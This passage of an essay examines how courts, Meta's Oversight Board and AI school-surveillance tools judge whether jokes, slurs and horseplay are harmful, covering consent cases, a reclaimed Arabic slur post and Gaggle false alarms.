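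Her other complaints are better evidence than her laughter, but they aren't conclusive, because complaining to a boss about his brother may be easier than complaining about the boss's own jokes. Her objection to one of Crouch's own comments, about a "pretty woman", weakens this point, though her lawyer argued that the comment was different because it belittled her work. The judge's list of circumstances supporting the finding about the WhatsApp messages included her maturity and her closeness to Crouch, but not his control over her job.

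The banter argument can also fail. Legal Futures' *Not just banter* reports that Megan Bratt, a legal secretary, won a sexual harassment claim against a firm in Lincoln. A colleague had jokingly called the firm's owner a "sexual predator". The tribunal held that flippant remarks can be harassment just as much as aggressive ones. Staff gave evidence in the owner's defence, and the tribunal strongly criticised what some of them said about Bratt. Colleagues know far more about an office than a moderator does, but they may depend on the person they are defending.

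### Consent to horseplay

In the English criminal case *R v Jones* (1986), a group of schoolboys threw two others into the air and let them hit the ground, causing serious injuries that included a ruptured spleen. There was evidence that the group had done this before without hurting anyone and that everybody treated it as a joke. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that this could be a defence, and the jury convicted the boys of inflicting grievous bodily harm (really serious injury).

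The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It held that people can consent to "rough and undisciplined horseplay", and that a defendant who does not intend injury has a defence if he genuinely believes the others consent, even if he is wrong. The judges found that the jury should have had the chance to consider whether the victims had consented, but made no finding of consent themselves.

Accounts of the case differ on whether the boys intended to catch the others. One summary says they did, while LawTeacher's *Consent Cases* says only that the boys let the others fall. This matters because trying to catch someone is a sign of restraint, much like pulling a punch, and would make the claim that it was a game easier to believe.

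*R v Aitken* (1992) applied the same principle to adults. Royal Air Force officers celebrating the end of their training set fire to three colleagues in fire-resistant suits. They put out the flames on the first two men without injury, but the third was badly burned. A court martial convicted the officers, but their appeal succeeded because the third man might have consented, or the officers might have believed that he had.

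In Jones, the earlier games had involved much the same group, so they are fairly good evidence of what its members accepted. In Aitken, the earlier jokes had been played on two other men. The third officer may have known what his colleagues were doing and stayed anyway, but the other men's good humour doesn't show that he was willing to have the same thing done to him.

The main objection to both rulings is that they protect people who misread a victim. A boy may go along with being thrown because he fears the throwers, and they may honestly take his silence for enthusiasm. A jury can reject a belief as too far-fetched to be genuine, but it can't convict merely because the boys should have asked. Defenders of the rule can reply that a serious criminal conviction should depend on what the defendant thought he was doing. A school could still punish the boys or forbid the game.

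Consent doesn't excuse every injury. In a 1981 case, two youths had agreed to settle an argument with their fists. The Court of Appeal reasoned, in a passage quoted on legalblog.ie, that an act someone consents to is ordinarily not an assault, and then asked when the public interest requires an exception. It held that the youths' agreement was no defence, because people shouldn't injure each other for no good reason. A punch that would be lawful in play can therefore be unlawful in a quarrel, even if both people agree to it.

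In *R v Brown* (judy.legal), a 1993 case about men who had injured one another in sadomasochistic sex, the House of Lords upheld the convictions by three votes to two, even though every participant had consented. Many lawyers find this hard to reconcile with *Jones*, because grown men's actual consent to planned injuries did not count, while schoolboys could escape conviction by wrongly believing that their victims were happy to be thrown. The best defence of the distinction is that the men meant to cause injury and the boys didn't, which is a real difference but has nothing to do with how willing the victims were.

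Civil courts have tried asking whether the contact was hostile. In *Wilson v Pringle* (judy.legal), one schoolboy pulled a bag off another's shoulder, and the other fell and was hurt. The judge couldn't reconcile the boys' accounts. The Court of Appeal held that touching someone is battery only if it is hostile, and left the facts for a trial. In a later case, Lord Goff doubted this test because a friendly slap on the back can go too far without being hostile. His objection also applies to banter, since a friend can mean well and still say something the target has not accepted.

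### Five reviews of one Instagram post

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Its *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerned ten pictures that an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted in November 2021. The pictures showed Arabic words that people use against men they consider effeminate. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the author explained that they had been called one of the words, did not encourage anyone to use them, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

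Five moderators reviewed the post in turn, and all of them spoke fluent Arabic.

| What led to the review | Result |
|---|---|
| A report for nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| A report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| The author's appeal | Restored |
| A report for hate speech | Removed |
| The author's second appeal | Removal upheld |

Meta later restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it. The Board pointed out that this safeguard works only for posts that Meta's staff notice, so it is least likely to help people who write in other languages or belong to groups with few members at the company.

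The Board called the removal a clear error under Meta's written exception for slurs. The caption stated the author's purpose, and the rest of the post supported it. The Board added that authors don't always have to state their intent if the context makes it clear.

Unlike the onlookers in most of the cases discussed so far, who lack information, these moderators had the explanation in front of them, and three of the five still chose removal. Nobody knows why, because Meta doesn't ask moderators to record their reasons. The Board suspected that the moderators' guidance was inadequate, partly because it was available only in English. An audit that treated their majority vote as the correct label would have marked a model wrong for leaving the post up.

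The Board also found that Meta tested how accurately it enforced its hate speech rules overall, but did not measure how well it distinguished permitted reclamation from abuse. In an earlier case about Indigenous art, the Board had already recommended testing the exceptions to these rules separately. Meta objected that it had no easy way to collect a sample of posts that fall under the exceptions.

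A single list of slurs is hard to maintain. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the slurs from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. People the Board consulted also warned that some audiences may keep hearing a word as a slur whatever the speaker intends.

This case was easier to decide than one in which a gay man greets a friend with the same word, because the post discussed the slurs at length and explained why it was doing so. The Board's reasoning would also allow the greeting if the context made its meaning clear.

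### The Board's work on language models

Meta's shift from human moderators to AI has raised new concerns for the Board. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), Aswad, Carozza and the Board's two other co-chairs welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results. They gave no error rates of their own.

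The Board's first test of language models, Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), examined a different problem and found that leading models were less willing to write criticism of governments that restrict free expression. In October, Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on moderation itself, which is meant to produce guidance for the whole industry.

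CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded to that research by warning that people use humour and disclaimers to make hateful posts look harmless. A model that allowed every post with a statement of good intent would have kept the Arabic post up, but it would also have been easy to fool. The account's regular posts about queer Arab culture were better evidence than its disclaimer, because they would be much harder for a bigot to fake.

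### When school software flags a joke

American schools use monitoring software to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how an alert from one such program, Gaggle, led to the arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, though she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans.

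Police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, who agreed that the joke was wrong, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

The software correctly detected that the words described killing people. The earlier teasing made it much more likely that she was joking, and an adult could have read the chat and spoken to the girls before calling the police. Tennessee law gave the school less discretion than usual to do this, because since 2023 it has required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school hadn't used the program as intended, which is to catch problems before they become police matters. He said he wished the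 school had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

His reply is fair in that Gaggle didn't arrest anyone. But a company that sells alerts to schools can expect some schools to involve the police, particularly where the law requires it.

The investigation also obtained figures from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of these nonissues, including more than 200 alerts about homework. The program once removed a photography class's pictures because it wrongly detected nudity. The district said it had adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. Officials also said that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one school board member defended it as a trade-off for the greater good. Some current and former students have sued the district.

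A school could reasonably accept two false alarms for every real problem if a false alarm leads to a short talk with a counsellor. That ratio is much harder to defend if the response is an arrest or a forced stay in hospital. WUWF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025) reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, so the hospitalisations weren't necessarily all mistakes.

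Deepfake Watch describes other alerts, including one about a pupil who wrote that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs. In another case, a teenager asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class, then told police he had only been "trolling" the friend. His explanation may well have been true, but a boy with a real plan could have said the same, so officers had good reason to check with the friend and look for other evidence.

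These errors probably affect historically marginalised pupils more than others. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* cites emerging research that monitoring tools are more common in the schools that serve them. Alerts also create sensitive records. Pique Newsmagazine's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that when reporters asked the schools in Vancouver, Washington, what Gaggle had flagged, officials accidentally gave them links to pupils' private writing that anyone could open without a password.

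### What the deciders could find out

The human deciders relied on several kinds of evidence that a moderation model usually lacks. Platforms could collect some of it.

| Evidence | Example | Could a platform get it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the target talks to friends | Evans called a friend "fat paddy" | Yes, if they talk on the platform |
| Whether the target objects to other remarks | Nunn complained about the brother's messages | Partly, from replies and reports |
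| What happened on earlier occasions | The schoolboys had played the game before | Rarely, if it happened offline |
| What the speaker knew about the target | Only one colleague knew of Evans's Traveller links | Only by asking |
| What people nearby thought | The director who sat near Evans's team | Only by asking |
| The speaker's stated purpose | The caption on the Arabic post | Yes, it was in the post |

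An AI could ask these questions too, but it would have trouble checking the answers. The tribunal in Evans's case compared what several witnesses said and listened to a phone call that Evans had secretly recorded. Evans thought the recording would help him, but the tribunal thought he was the one who sounded aggressive, and became more doubtful about his account of how others had treated him.

A platform also can't hold an 11-day hearing about each insult, though it could reserve careful review for cases with serious consequences, such as a permanent ban. Schools have an easier task because a teacher can ask the people involved in person.

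### Why these cases can't provide error rates

Which cases reach a court or an appeals board depends on who complains and which disputes get selected. Evans and his employer tried to agree on a payment before his case was heard. If they had succeeded, there would have been no ruling, whatever the merits of his claim. People too frightened to complain don't appear in the record either.

The Oversight Board chooses its cases, and in the Arabic case Meta had already admitted the mistake. If only 1 percent of a platform's removals are wrong, a board that picks 20 removals because they look like mistakes might still overturn 18 of them, a rate of 90 percent.

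Appeals also do not show how often the first decision was right. In both employment cases, the appeal judges asked whether the tribunal had made a legal error, not whether they would have reached the same verdict. A decision could therefore be upheld even if the tribunal had misjudged how someone felt about an insult.

The figures from Lawrence are more useful because they cover every alert in a period instead of a few striking ones. They suggest that a little over a third of the alerts were justified, if the officials judged them correctly. But they don't show how often harmless writing triggers an alert. About 800 needless alerts would be 8 percent of 10,000 harmless documents but only 0.08 percent of a million. The figures also leave out any threats the software missed. The needless alerts include homework and photographs as well as jokes between friends.
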